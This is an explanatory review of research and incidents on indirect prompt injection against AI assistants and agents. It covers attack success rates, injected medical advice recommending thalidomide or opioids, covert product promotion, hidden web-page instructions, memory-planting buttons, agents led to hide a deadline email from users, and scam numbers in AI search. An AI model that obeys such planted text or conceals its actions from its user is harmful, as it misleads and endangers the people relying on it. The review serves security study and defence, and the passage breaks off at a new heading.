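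Newer models do better on tests of this kind. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, reports that attackers allowed up to 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time against Claude Opus 5, 16.5% against Meta's Muse Spark and 20.0% against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A single attempt against Sol succeeded 3.1% of the time. The comparison seems to come from Anthropic's own report on Opus 5, so Anthropic, which has a stake in the result, probably chose the test.

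Willison (2026) discusses a public challenge in which about 6,000 attempts to break one AI assistant failed. If those attempts were a random sample of all possible attacks, the true success rate would very probably be below 0.05% (3 ÷ 6,000). But they included only attacks the contestants thought of, and Willison points out that someone with a more sophisticated approach might still succeed.

### Injected medical advice

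The highest rates in a medical journal come from Lee, Jun and colleagues (2025), in *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice*, published in *JAMA Network Open* that December. They wrote twelve conversations between a patient and a chatbot, and chose a harmful or useless recommendation as the target for each. The worst targets included:

- thalidomide, which causes severe birth defects, for nausea in pregnancy
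- methotrexate, another drug that pregnant women must avoid, together with ginseng
- oxycodone, an addictive opioid, for a tension headache or toothache
- the painkiller meperidine for a patient taking an antidepressant that makes it toxic

The mildest target was red ginseng for diabetes or high blood pressure, where the danger is that the patient delays proper treatment.

Each conversation had six turns. The patient first described a complaint and answered questions. At turn 3, the patient asked for treatment, and the researchers' program added the injected text. For the milder target recommendations, this text fitted the recommendation to the patient's situation. For most of the worst ones, it contained invented research reviews or treatment guidelines. The chatbot made its main recommendation at turn 4. The patient then asked about safety, and the chatbot gave follow-up advice at turn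 6.

The main experiment ran each conversation three times on each of three small, cheap models, producing 108 injected dialogues and 108 controls. The table shows how many injected dialogues contained the unsafe recommendation.

| Model | Turn 4 | Turn 6 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 36 of 36 | 30 of 36 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 36 of 36 | 31 of 36 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 30 of 36 | 14 of 36 |
| All three | 102 of 108 (94.4%) | 75 of 108 (69.4%) |

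Only 4 of the 108 controls contained the unsafe recommendation at turn 4, so the injected text clearly caused most of the harm at that turn. Its effect is less clear in the opioid conversations at turn 6, where half of the injected dialogues still recommended the drug, but so did 10 of 36 controls. The injection therefore accounts for about 22 percentage points of the 50% rate.

Lee and colleagues report that attacks succeeded in 33 of 36 dialogues with an extremely harmful target. But they list five such conversations, which makes 45 dialogues. They seem to have swapped this result with the one for the next level of harm, and the failures they list for Claude 3 Haiku fit this explanation. If so, the correct figure is 42 of 45, or 93.3%, which hardly changes the conclusion.

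In October 2025, the researchers tested the thalidomide case on three leading models of the time. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro recommended the drug in all five runs, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in four. None recommended it in the controls. Five runs are enough to show that the danger isn't limited to small models, but not to estimate a rate. A model that recommended the drug 55% of the time would do so in all five runs in about one experiment out of twenty.

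These results are weak evidence about an assistant that summarizes a web page, because the injected text was in the patient's own message. In the second experiment, hidden code in the browser added it before the message reached the model. An attacker could do this with a malicious browser extension, but not through the text of a web page or an email. Because the injected text appears to come from the user, the attack also gets around models' training to treat pages as information rather than instructions. Lee and colleagues also sent the messages straight to the models, without the filters a finished product might add.

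Another study is closer to the case of summarizing a dishonest document. Genetic Literacy Project's *AI medical advice* (2026) reports that researchers at the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai gave nine models more than a million prompts, some of which contained false claims in realistic hospital notes or social-media discussions. EMARKETER's *ChatGPT Health shows inconsistent safety safeguards in high-risk medical scenarios* describes what appears to be the same study and reports that the models accepted the false claim in 32% of the original prompts. One hospital note advised patients with bleeding from an inflamed gullet to drink cold milk, and several models failed to call this unsafe. The notes misled the models with false information, as does the ferry page that states the wrong number.

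### Paid places in a recommendation

Experiments on covert promotion usually give a model a list of products and test whether added text moves one of them up. Kumar and Lakkaraju used this design in 2024, showing the model every product at once. Several attacks followed, including StealthRank in 2025, which searches for wording that raises a product's rank without looking suspicious. *Are LLMs Reliable Rankers?* (2025) reviews this early work, which also covered conversational search.

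An attack called CORE shows how the newer experiments work. *SCI-Defense* (2026) applies it to Amazon searches with about ten listings each:

1. The researchers choose the last listing as the one to promote.
2. A language model writes text for that listing, in the style of either a reasoned argument or a customer review.
3. A second model ranks the listings.
4. If the chosen listing isn't first, the attacking model rewrites the text, up to five times.

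A success rate from this procedure counts the best of several attempts, and the attacker sees the ranking after each one. A real seller can do the same by asking a shopping assistant about their own product before publishing the text. But *SCI-Defense* uses the same small model, GPT-4o mini, to write the attacks and rank the products, and attacks may work better on the model that wrote them than on the unknown model a shop uses.

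Promotional text doesn't have to give the assistant an order. In *GEO-Bench* (2026), the attacking model may add up to 60 words of natural product copy, with no appeal to the AI and no words such as "best" or "recommend". Another model then judges whether the description is written to influence a ranking system or to inform a buyer. These purposes are hard to tell apart because sellers wrote persuasive descriptions long before assistants read them, and if the added claims are true, the result may be ordinary advertising.

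Explicit orders can even backfire. *The Injection Paradox* (2026) describes a test in which seven OpenAI and Anthropic models were given 40 documents as search results and asked to recommend wireless earbuds. When the documents contained an explicit order to promote a brand, safety-trained models suppressed that brand instead. A seller might therefore attack a competitor by planting an explicit order to promote it. The experiment covered only one kind of product and used only Korean text, so the effect may not generalize.

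An attack's measured effect also depends on how success is defined. *Incumbent Advantage* (2026), a study of brand bias, has the model rank ten products for a 25-year-old programmer with oily skin in one measure and pick just one product in the other. An attack that moved a face cream from ninth place to second would have a large effect on the ranking but none on the single pick.

Showing the model every product also skips a step that many shopping services perform. *Can It Reach the Generator?* (2026) examines whether a poisoned listing survives the search that selects products for the model:

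P(recommended) = P(search selects it) × P(model recommends it once selected)

As an invented example, if the search selects a poisoned listing 20% of the time and the model then recommends it 80% of the time, the attack works in 16% of requests. The older design would give a rate of 80%. However, the older design may be more realistic for a browser assistant, because a user who shares several open tabs and asks for a comparison has already selected the products.

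### Altered summaries and documents

*Decoding Latent Attack Surfaces in LLMs* (2025) tests whether instructions hidden in web pages change AI summaries. The researchers put the instructions in parts of the page that visitors don't see, such as metadata and image descriptions, and compared the results with summaries of clean pages. The attacks changed 29.29% of summaries by Meta's Llama 4 Scout and 15.71% of those by Google's much smaller Gemma 9B. In one example, the hidden text made the model summarize customer reviews in the voice of a pirate. It is easy to tell that this attack worked, but a model that follows a harmless instruction may still refuse to invent a phone number.

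The hidden text can also consist of invisible characters. *Reverse CAPTCHA* (2026) used such characters to encode one answer to a question while the visible text called for another. No model gave the hidden answer in more than 16.9% of cases without tools, but every model gave it far more often with them, presumably because it could run code to decode the characters. These results count only responses that contained the hidden answer alone. The researchers put responses with both answers in a separate category, although a reader would still have seen the attacker's answer.

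*When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026) tests models that write compliance documents from source material containing hostile instructions. On average, attacks succeeded 10.7% of the time against Claude Sonnet 5, 55.8% against GPT-4o and between 83.8% and 89.7% against three small open models. Sonnet 5 never obeyed a plain order to override its task, and attacks that tried to suppress content worked against it 5% of the time, so other attacks must have worked much more often to produce the 10.7% average. The researchers didn't check whether the models' documents were correct without an attack, so the rates don't account for ordinary errors.

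Attacks hidden in legal documents had some of the highest success rates. *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026) includes tests in which hidden text is meant to make an AI agent conceal a judge's conflict of interest or insert damaging admissions into a court filing. The first attack succeeded in up to 87.5% of attempts and the second in up to 88.2%, depending on the model and the software that ran it. Across all the legal attacks, the success rate was about 66% against GPT-5.2 and about 10% to 13% against Claude Opus 4.6.

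*Beyond Instruction Override* (2026) measures attacks that tamper with the user's task instead of replacing it, so a document may be wrong in one place but otherwise do what the user asked. These attacks succeeded 11.1% of the time against Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 23.2% against DeepSeek V3.1. Under attack, the five models tested still completed between 79.5% and 89.6% of the users' tasks. Checking only whether the assistant completed the task would therefore miss many of these attacks.

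### The largest contest

Gray Swan also ran the largest public contest on indirect prompt injection, with support from AI companies and the UK and US governments' AI institutes. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, competing for a share of $40,000 in prizes. Of these attempts, 8,648 (3.2%) succeeded.

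Most of the scenarios combined a hijacked action with a misleading answer. In one, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails. The contestant writes part of a marketing email and has to make the assistant mark a message about a contract deadline as read, then leave it out of the summary, so the user misses the deadline.

A program checked whether the agent had carried out the harmful action. A language model then scored the final answer from 0 to 10 on whether it concealed the attack and, in some scenarios, misled the user in a particular way. In 32 of the 41 scenarios, an attack had to pass both checks. The table gives results for four models, and its last column shows how often the answer passed the second check when the agent had carried out the action.

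| Model | Attack success rate | Harmful actions with an answer that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 8.5% | About 53% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.3% | 41.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.0% | 37.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.5% | 23.7% |

Gemini carried out the harmful action in about 16% of attempts and concealed it from the user in 53% of those, which gives its success rate of 8.5%. In the rest, the user had some clue. Counting only concealed attacks roughly halves Gemini's rate and cuts Opus's to about a quarter of its original value. No users took part, so the second check, for concealment, relies on a language model's prediction of what a user would notice.

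Attacks that succeed equally often can differ widely in how well they stay hidden from the user. *Will the User Ever Know?* (2026) compares several attacks on AgentDojo, a common set of tests for agents that use tools. On one model, two attacks each worked about 32% of the time. One of them, designed by the researchers, steers the final answer back to what the user asked for. It stayed hidden from the user in 23.8% of attempts, about nine times as often as the other. Permiso's attack on ChatGPT's page summaries similarly placed a genuine summary above the false notice.

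Determined attackers could still break models that had low attack success rates in the contest. Contestants broke Opus 4.5 in 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted toward the results, and Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37. Successes also rose steadily with the number of attempts, so contestants weren't running out of ideas.

Attacks that worked on one model often worked on others. Dziemian and colleagues reran 2,679 successful attacks, which succeeded 2.5% of the time against Opus 4.5 and 53% against Alibaba's Qwen3 VL. The 44 attacks that had originally succeeded against Opus were the most dangerous, working between 44% and 81% of the time on every other model. None of the attacks that had originally succeeded against Qwen worked on Opus. An attacker who doesn't know which assistant a victim uses would therefore do best to practice on the most resistant one. *CounterSteer* (2026) reports a lower transfer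 rate in data from an email contest, where text that had worked on one defended model worked on a second in 14.3% of resubmissions. The rate ranged from 4.5% to 38.9%, depending on the defense.

Dziemian and colleagues call their rates an upper bound for attacks limited to one turn, because contestants could read the whole conversation and knew exactly what the agent had to do, while a stranger writing a web page knows much less. But the rates are averages over 464 people, including many poor attempts, and an expert can do better. In Gray Swan's own test with strong attacks, single attempts against Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time, nine times the rate in the contest.

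The organizers also had interests in the outcome. Anthropic proposed the contest and advised on its design, and its models performed best. Contestants saw the models under random names, so they are unlikely to have deliberately favored any of them. Gray Swan has continued the contest through 2026, according to *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). In December, Gray Swan (2026) launched a public tracker that includes indirect prompt injection. Gray Swan says it pays for those tests itself.

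### The browser-fuzzing paper

Fuzzing means testing software with large numbers of automatically generated inputs. Cohen's *In-Browser LLM-Guided Fuzzing for Real-Time Prompt Injection Testing in Agentic AI Browsers* (October 2025) proposed using it on browser assistants. His program builds a web page with a hidden link and text that urges the assistant to click it. If the assistant doesn't click, a language model rewrites the page and the program tries again.

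The paper's abstract says that all the AI browsers and extensions tested blocked simple attacks, but that by the tenth round even the best failed in 58% to 74% of cases. The paper also contains the figure of 67% in two places, and neither gives a measurement of a real product:

- In a table, 67% is the tenth-round result for an unnamed "Native AI Browser A". The caption calls the table illustrative and its success rates projected.
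- In the discussion, Cohen writes that his program found 67% of AI navigation assistants could be made to suggest an attacker's address. He doesn't name the assistants, say how many there were or give any data.

Elsewhere he contradicts the abstract, saying that his test agent was "an in-house simulation" and that the results don't reflect the security of any particular product. He also describes the lower rates in another table, from 5% to 15%, as illustrative.

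Some of the numbers are also inconsistent. Cohen's formula for the share of attacks that get past a defense after i rounds, 1 − e^(−0.23i), gives 50% at round three, but his table lists 0% to 8% for the six products. A chart attributes 42% of 28 successful attacks to phishing emails, but no whole number of attacks gives that percentage, since 11 of 28 is 39% and 12 of 28 is 43%.

The abstract's 73% rate for page summaries also doesn't measure false statements in them, because Cohen's program counts a success only when the assistant clicks the hidden link. Rewriting text that fails is a sensible method, since real attackers do it too. But neither the 67% nor the 73% is evidence about Comet, Chrome or any other browser. Lee and colleagues cite the paper, though not these figures, when they argue that browser code could alter a patient's messages.

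### Why the rates disagree

Claude Sonnet 4.5 appears in four of these studies, with very different results.

| Study | What counted as success | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Dziemian and colleagues | A harmful action, usually with an answer that concealed it | 1.0% |
| *Beyond Instruction Override* | A change in how the model carried out the user's task | 11.1% |
| *DTap*, legal tests | The attacker's goal in a legal task, such as concealing a conflict of interest | 26.6% |
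| Lee and colleagues | A recommendation of thalidomide in pregnancy, after a change to the user's own message | 4 of 5 |

The model is the same in all four rows, so its version can't explain the differences. The attacker's position explains much of the last row, and the demand for concealment explains part of the first. The rates also depend on which attempts are counted. Dziemian and colleagues divided successes by all attempts, including those that contestants abandoned without submitting them for judging. Counting only the 67,634 submitted attacks would have raised the overall rate from 3.2% to 12.8%.

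Speakers can describe the same contest with very different figures. In *Current State of AI Agent Security*, a talk about an earlier and even larger contest on many kinds of policy violations, the speaker says attackers had a 100% success rate on all the agents and caused one violation in every 25 chats, or 4%. The first figure means that every agent failed at least once.

Judges disagree most about partial successes. *Security Assessment of DeepSeek Harness with A.I.G* (2026) applies two judges to the same 14,560 runs. The judges rated 5.6% and 5.3% of the runs as full successes, but when partial compliance also counted, the rates were 7.6% and 12.6%. This disagreement matters for unsafe outputs because a summary that repeats half of a false warning may still frighten its reader.

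Changing the attacks can reverse a ranking of models. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's own tests of indirect injection found average attack success rates of 3.77% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 3.32% for Terra and 2.94% for Luna. Sol was slightly more vulnerable than the other two. In the comparison Schneier gives, Sol was the least vulnerable, with an attack success rate of 20.0% within 15 attempts, compared with 30.4% for Terra and 43.9% for Luna.

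Attack success varies by model version, but newer models aren't always safer. In *INFUSE* (2026), attacks worked on GPT-5 in 26.3% of runs, on the later GPT-5.4 in 12.6% and on the small GPT-5 Nano in 8.4%. A weak model can also score well by missing the attack. *DTap* attributes one open model's fairly low rate of 30.9% to limits on how much text it could handle, which made it overlook the hidden instructions.

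Finally, results for a bare model may not hold for products built on it. Dziemian and colleagues asked companies to switch off their filters, so the contest couldn't measure what those filters would have stopped. A product can also make a model more vulnerable, for example by giving it tools or passing on text that the user can't see. VentureBeat reported that Anthropic's published rates for Claude Opus 4.6 ranged from 0% to 78.6%, depending on where and how people used it. Gray Swan has since opened a contest against agents in software that companies ship, and its results should better reflect how products behave.

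Even a perfect success rate for a product wouldn't show how many people receive harmful answers. That also depends on how much of what they read is hostile:

harmful answers = all answers × share based on poisoned material × attack success rate

If an assistant writes a million summaries and one page in 10,000 is poisoned, one user would see the attacker's text at a success rate of 1%, and about 27 would at 26.6%. If one page in 100 were poisoned, 100 users would see it even at the 1% rate, so the share of poisoned material can matter more than the choice of model.

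## What has been observed on the public web and in use

Researchers have searched web pages, links in emails and AI search answers to find out how much hostile text assistants encounter in ordinary use. Experiments can't measure this, because the experimenters plant the text themselves. The researchers have found thousands of instructions addressed to AI systems, most of them crude, and fraud that relies on false information rather than instructions to the AI.

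### Google's scan of archived pages

Google's *AI threats in the wild* (April 2026) reports a search for prompt injections in Common Crawl, a public archive that saves two to three billion web pages a month. A program first looked for phrases common in prompt injections, such as those that address the reader as an AI. Gemini then assessed the purpose of the suspicious text and whether it belonged on the page, and people checked the results. The later steps were necessary because most of the matching pages were harmless, such as articles that quote an injection to explain it.

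The remaining text fell into five groups:

- Pranks included an invisible instruction to change the assistant's tone.
- Guidance asked assistants to add relevant context to their summaries of a page.
- Promotion told assistants to favor a business over its competitors. One elaborate example seemed to come from automated marketing software.
- Deterrence told AI systems to stay away. One site tried to lure them to a page that never finishes loading.
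- Malicious text tried to steal data or delete the user's files.

Guidance and promotion have the most direct effect on what a user sees. A site owner who wants a helpful note in an assistant's summary uses the same method as one who wants undeserved praise. Google regards guidance as benign but acknowledges that it could easily become malicious if it added false information or sent the user to another site.

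Google repeated the scan on several versions of the archive and found 32% more malicious text in February 2026 than in November 2025. It published no counts, so the increase could be a few cases or thousands. The malicious category covers only data theft and destruction, so the figure doesn't show whether promotion or false answers became more common.

Most of the malicious text seemed to come from individual site owners running experiments or playing pranks. Google saw few of the advanced data-theft methods that researchers had published in 2025. It expects attacks to become more frequent and more sophisticated as assistants become more capable and attackers automate their work.

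### How many pages contain instructions

Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, published the counts that Google's report lacks. They searched 1.2 billion addresses, about half of Common Crawl's October 2025 snapshot, for 3,963 phrases and found 27,860 matches. After a partly manual review, they confirmed 12,075 of these as instructions to a machine. The instructions were on 9,676 pages, or about one page in 124,000.

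Two other search services, which index devices connected to the internet, brought the total to 15,387 instructions. The researchers sorted them by purpose, with some instructions in more than one group:

| Purpose | Instructions |
|---|---|
| Make the AI produce garbage, such as random numbers | 8,469 |
| Keep AI systems from reusing personal or copyrighted material | 4,093 |
| Expose automated visitors, for instance by making them include a telltale word | 3,096 |
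| Improve a reputation, by promoting a product, demanding a good review or claiming authority for the page | 1,521 |
| Steal data | 13 |

Only about a tenth of the instructions tried to improve a reputation, the purpose closest to covert promotion. The collection also contained 1,262 copies of an instruction to send the user to a different site, but all came from one host. Most page owners seem to have been fighting the companies that collect their text, with little interest in the person reading a summary.

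More than half of the instructions were in HTTP headers, the technical information that a server sends along with a page, so a browser assistant that receives only the page's text would not receive them. Khodayari and colleagues found that instructions inside the page were less common on the 10,000 most popular sites, although some categories, including shopping and job listings, had raised rates even there.

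The instructions tend to stay on pages for a long time. The researchers found copies of some affected pages from a year earlier, and 66% of those copies already contained an instruction. An update that makes an assistant more likely to follow such instructions may therefore cause it to act on text that has been on a page for months.

Khodayari and colleagues tested whether the instructions work by asking 13 models to summarize pages containing 100 different ones. Each model received every page in four formats, making 5,200 runs. The models followed the instruction in 3.9% of runs when they received plain text, but in 1.1% when they received the page's HTML code. The code shows that a sentence is hidden or in a comment, while in plain text it looks like any other sentence. Some HTML runs also failed because the page was too long for the model, which lowered the rate without making the model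 safer.

Small models followed 8.0% of the instructions in plain text. The closed commercial models followed instructions in five of 800 runs across all formats (0.6%) and pointed out the attack in a quarter of their runs. In six runs, a model flagged the instruction as malicious but still followed it.

The plain-text rate may underestimate how often the model follows instructions that reach it. If some of the 100 instructions were in headers or comments, converting the page to plain text would have removed them first.

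### Unit 42's injected pages

Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, published a report in March 2026 on web pages containing injected instructions. Drawing on the company's monitoring of the web, it describes twelve cases, some of which could have changed what an assistant told its user. A site posing as a well-known betting platform recommended itself in its footer as the only trustworthy one. A spa in Costa Rica hid a request on its page for a review that praised it, compared it favorably with competitors and left out anything negative.

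The most elaborate page advertised "military glasses" with a fake discount and fake customer comments. It contained 24 attempts to make an AI system approve the advertisement. The page's creator hid some in invisible text, encoded others and repeated the instruction in several languages, so a filter that caught most of them might still miss one. The target was a company's ad checker, not an assistant, but the victims would have been people who saw the approved advertisement. Unit 42 knows of no confirmed case in which such an attack has fooled a working ad checker.

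Of the instructions Unit 42 detected, 28.6% were meant to produce irrelevant output, 14.2% to destroy data and 9.5% to get past content moderation. Unit 42 didn't say how many pages these percentages represent. It rates severity by the author's intent, not by what the text could achieve. A hidden comment with instructions for an AI to delete its database therefore counts as critical, although Google considers similar text unlikely to succeed.

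Unit 42 concludes that indirect prompt injection is "being actively weaponized". The betting site and the advertisement support this, since both seem to be attempts at fraud. But neither case shows that an AI system followed the injected instructions, and Unit 42 is part of Palo Alto Networks, which sells protection against such attacks.

The two investigations also differ on how often the instructions are hidden. Unit 42 classified 37.8% of the delivery methods it found as visible text, while Khodayari and colleagues found that about 87% of instructions were invisible to a visitor. The 87% includes instructions in headers and other parts of a page that browsers never display. Visible text can also go unnoticed, as in the footer of the betting site.

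Repeated wording is weak evidence of organized activity, because site owners copying the same joke from one another would also produce it. Khodayari and colleagues found that 54 templates accounted for 95% of the instructions. The security company Forcepoint also saw shared templates and took them as a sign of organized tools, according to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*. Neither Google nor Forcepoint found evidence of a sophisticated, coordinated campaign.

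### Preferences planted in memory

The best evidence of organized promotion comes from email. Microsoft (2026) reported in February that companies were using "Summarize with AI" buttons to plant a preference for themselves in an assistant's memory. The method relies on links, supported by most major assistants, that open the assistant with a request already typed in.

1. A company puts the button on its blog. The link behind it contains a request to summarize the article, followed by an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source.
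2. A reader clicks the button. The assistant opens and receives the whole request as if the reader had written it.
3. The assistant summarizes the article and may also save the company's claim in its memory.
4. Weeks later, the reader asks the assistant to recommend a product. The saved claim enters the context, and the model may favor the company.

The instruction is part of the user's own message, as in Lee and colleagues' medical experiment, so training a model to distrust web pages doesn't help. The user gets the summary they wanted and has little reason to check what else the assistant did. They may have forgotten the article by the time the biased answer appears.

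Over 60 days, Microsoft examined links to AI assistants in email traffic and found about 50 different prompts of this kind from 31 companies in 14 industries. The companies were all real businesses, and one sold security products. Several prompts concerned health or financial advice. The most aggressive were written to make the assistant store entire advertisements, including lists of product features. Microsoft traced the practice to free tools that marketers can add to a website, which explains why so many unrelated companies used similar wording.

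These figures count prompts and don't show how many people clicked or how many assistants saved the claim. Microsoft illustrated the sequence on a made-up website and showed the site listed in an assistant's memory afterwards, which is good evidence for the third step. Its evidence for the fourth is much weaker. The report describes a hypothetical finance chief who commits millions to a supplier on an assistant's biased advice. Microsoft also says that the effect varied between assistants and over time, and that some previously reported behaviors in Copilot no longer occurred.

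Still, the companies did this because they expected to gain from it. A reader can undo the damage by deleting any of the assistant's saved memories they don't recognize, but someone who doesn't know the button saved anything is unlikely to check.

### False numbers in search answers

Fraudsters have had clearer success by publishing false information, like the wrong number on the ferry page. According to The Washington Post's *Google's AI pointed him to a customer service number* (2025), Alex Rivlin needed a shuttle to a cruise ship in Venice and searched Google for Royal Caribbean's phone number. He called one that he said he found in an AI Overview, the generated answer that Google puts above some search results.

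The man who answered knew what the shuttles cost and where they stopped. He offered to waive some fees, and Rivlin agreed to pay $768 and gave his card details. Rivlin became suspicious when he didn't recognize the company name on the charge. When two more false charges appeared the next day, he canceled the card and got the charges reversed.

Fraudsters post a phone number on review sites and message boards and claim that it is a company's support line. If enough pages repeat the claim, a search engine may treat it as reliable, so the fraud doesn't need an instruction to the AI. The Post's reporter found Google and ChatGPT giving the same number for other cruise lines, including Disney's. Google said it had acted on several of the examples and was working on rarer queries. OpenAI said that many of the pages behind ChatGPT's answer seemed to be gone already, but that its information could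 take time to update.

Rivlin's case was not isolated:

- In India, a user called a number from an AI Overview for the grocery service Swiggy Instamart. Android Central's *Google's AI Overviews led users astray* reports that the supposed agent asked the user to share their screen and accept a payment request. The service has no phone line.
- The security company Aurascape reported in December 2025 that fraudsters were planting false airline numbers for AI systems to find. In one of its tests, Perplexity gave a fraudulent number as the official Emirates reservations line, according to Frank on Fraud's *AI Search Poisoning*. The fraudsters had placed their numbers on hacked websites, in YouTube videos and in Yelp reviews.
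- Graphika, a company that studies online manipulation, found AI search features listing fraudulent numbers for people who wanted to report fraud on Apple Pay, Venmo or Cash App. The fraudsters had put PDFs on hacked sites, some of them belonging to governments and schools, because search engines tend to trust those sites.

Security Boulevard's *AI Overviews Rife With Scam Phone Numbers* (2026) describes a report by the magazine Wired that AI Overviews were still giving out scam phone numbers in March 2026.

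These answers came from AI search, which chooses its own sources. An integrated assistant that summarizes one open page would repeat the false number only if that page contained it. But many browser assistants also search the web, which exposes them to the same problem. *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (2026) shows that planted comments can end up even in long reports that AI prototypes compile from many sources.

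Two search specialists told the Post that Google already has verified business information and should take phone numbers only from it. Doing so would have prevented Rivlin's loss if that information included the right number. It wouldn't help with claims that nobody has verified, such as whether a small company's product works.

### Confirmed victims

None of the investigations by Google, Unit 42, Microsoft or Khodayari and colleagues identifies anyone harmed by an answer that followed a planted instruction. Rivlin is a documented victim of a false AI answer, but the AI repeated false content rather than following a planted instruction. The link to the AI Overview is based on his own account, supported by the reporter, who found the same number in other AI answers.

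The lack of confirmed victims is only partly reassuring. Rivlin found out because money left his account and he remembered where he had seen the number. Someone who buys an inferior product on an assistant's advice has nothing similar to alert them. To confirm a case, an investigator would need the assistant's answer, the page as it was at the time, and some evidence that the instruction caused the answer. Users rarely keep any of these, and the assistant's provider may have some of them but would need a reason to look.

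### What the searches miss

The number of instructions a scan finds depends on how much it searches and how much it recognizes:

instructions found = instructions planted × share searched × share recognized

As a hypothetical example, a scan that covers 30% of the places where attackers plant instructions and detects 40% of the instructions in those places would find only 12% of all planted instructions. The real percentages are unknown.

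Public archives don't contain private email, calendar invitations or shared work files, where several of the attacks on Gemini and Copilot began. Microsoft did study email traffic, but it looked for links to assistants, not white text in the messages. Common Crawl also leaves out most social media. A hostile site can also show its instructions only to AI visitors and serve a harmless page to the archive.

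Scans are just as limited in what they can recognize. All those whose method has been described began with a search for known phrases, mostly in English. Forcepoint listed four such phrases in *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild*. This kind of search can miss an instruction that is in an image, in another language or in new wording. Permiso got ChatGPT to display a false alert by describing a layout for the summary, and such a description needn't contain any of the usual phrases. A search for instructions also won't find false content that contains no instruction, such as a false phone number.

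Many of the search phrases Khodayari and colleagues used were variations on an order to drop earlier instructions, so they were bound to find mostly attempts to replace the AI's task outright. They report that 99% of the instructions they found did this, and suggest that defenses should look for it first. They describe their counts as a lower bound and say that subtler kinds of manipulation may exist.

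### Low rates on the web, high rates in demonstrations

In the HashJack tests, three assistant products displayed the attacker's text in every scenario that depended on the assistant's answer. In Khodayari and colleagues' tests, models followed real instructions from the web in 1.6% of all runs. The two results are compatible because the people who wrote the instructions had different aims and methods.

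A researcher who tests a product can revise the text until it works and then publish the version that worked. The successful texts usually fit the user's request, such as a support number added to a page about a bank. Most of the injected instructions on the web are fixed sentences with absurd demands, and the people who wrote them may never have tried them on an assistant. The tests also covered different systems, since Khodayari and colleagues gave pages to bare models and Simonovich used complete browsers.

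The web scan gives a rough estimate that about eight in a million randomly chosen pages contain an instruction the scan could recognize. If assistants summarized a million such pages as plain text and followed the instructions 3.9% of the time, fewer than one summary would be affected. Even if they followed every instruction, only about eight summaries would be affected, and most of those would contain nonsense that the user could easily spot.

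People don't open web pages at random, and a fraudster can send chosen victims a link or an email, using text that has already worked on the same assistant. The risk to those recipients is closer to what the demonstrations show, provided they ask the assistant about the page or email and the company hasn't yet fixed the flaw.

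## Whether readers notice a manipulated answer

A false answer does harm only if someone believes it or acts on it. Permiso's trust transfer claim is that people will, because they have learned from years of phishing to distrust emails but haven't learned to distrust Copilot's summary panel. Neither Permiso, which tested Copilot, nor the researchers who attacked browser assistants tested how readers respond.

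A direct test would show the same words to two groups:

trust transfer = average trust in the words as an assistant's answer − average trust in the same words in the original

A positive result would support Permiso. The nearest experiments each supply only part of this comparison.

### The same words with and without an AI label

Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, showed answers to nine questions, such as how often adults need vaccines, to a representative sample of 4,927 US adults. Each answer used the same text from Google's AI Overviews, but some participants saw it presented as AI search and others as ordinary search results. Participants then rated it for accuracy, believability, bias, completeness and trustworthiness.

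Contrary to trust transfer, readers on average trusted the text less when they thought AI had produced it, and were less willing to share it with a friend. The difference in trust didn't hold up in one of the study's robustness checks, so the safer conclusion is that the AI label did not increase trust in the text.

This doesn't contradict Permiso, which compares trust in Copilot with trust in a stranger's email. People may trust an assistant less than a search engine but more than an unknown sender. Frequent AI users also trusted the AI answers more than other participants did, and they are the people most likely to ask for a summary.

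Permiso also assumes that readers would have been suspicious of the original. In *The Obvious Invisible Threat* (2025), 39 people used manipulated web pages without an assistant, and 97.4% of them consented to malicious privacy policies. Hardly anyone reads privacy policies, so people are probably more careful with an email about their password. But if they already miss much of the deception in an original, an assistant can't make them much less careful.

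### Missing the manipulation

One experiment tested people on answers altered by injected text. In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) gave each of 303 people three of nine realistic tasks to do with AI agents, and every task contained an attack. The agents ran on GPT-4o, an old model, on which the attacks worked 98.9% of the time. Five of the attacks were indirect prompt injections. In one, hidden text in a résumé raised a candidate's ranking. In another, a patient's questionnaire made the agent report a dangerously high depression score. The other four attacks tampered with the agent's memory or tools.

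The researchers then asked whether participants had noticed anything unusual, and counted both "yes" and "unsure" as noticing. The rate depended on which warning a participant had seen:

- 8.6% with a single disclaimer at the start
- 20.0% with a reminder beside every answer
- 25.0% with an alert that interrupted the task when the output was suspicious

Fewer people could correctly describe the attack (2.7% with the disclaimer and 17.2% with the interrupting alert). Requiring a correct description is a harsh standard, since a manager can reject an odd ranking without knowing that the résumé contained hidden text.

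The exact rates are doubtful. Every group faced attacks, so nobody knows how many people would have found something odd in an unmanipulated answer. There was also no group without a warning. The text describes three groups of about 100 people, but the tables give 183, 60 and 60. The paper also presents the rates as shares of participants, which would mean 14.1% of participants noticed an attack overall, but it counts 85 people, or 28%, as having noticed one. The rates may be shares of tasks instead. Even on the higher count, 72% of participants noticed none of the attacks they encountered.

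Technical knowledge didn't help. With the disclaimer, IT and coding specialists noticed the manipulated answer 6.8% of the time and other participants 9.6%. Li and colleagues call this an "Expert's Paradox", but a gap that small could easily be due to chance. About three-quarters of participants said beforehand that they often or always double-checked AI output, and they did no better than the rest.

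People who had little trust in the agent's answer noticed something wrong 23% of the time, compared with 7% for those who trusted it more. The researchers conclude that skepticism protects people. However, participants rated their trust after doing the task, so some may have trusted the answer less because they had already spotted a fault in it.

### Noticing and complying

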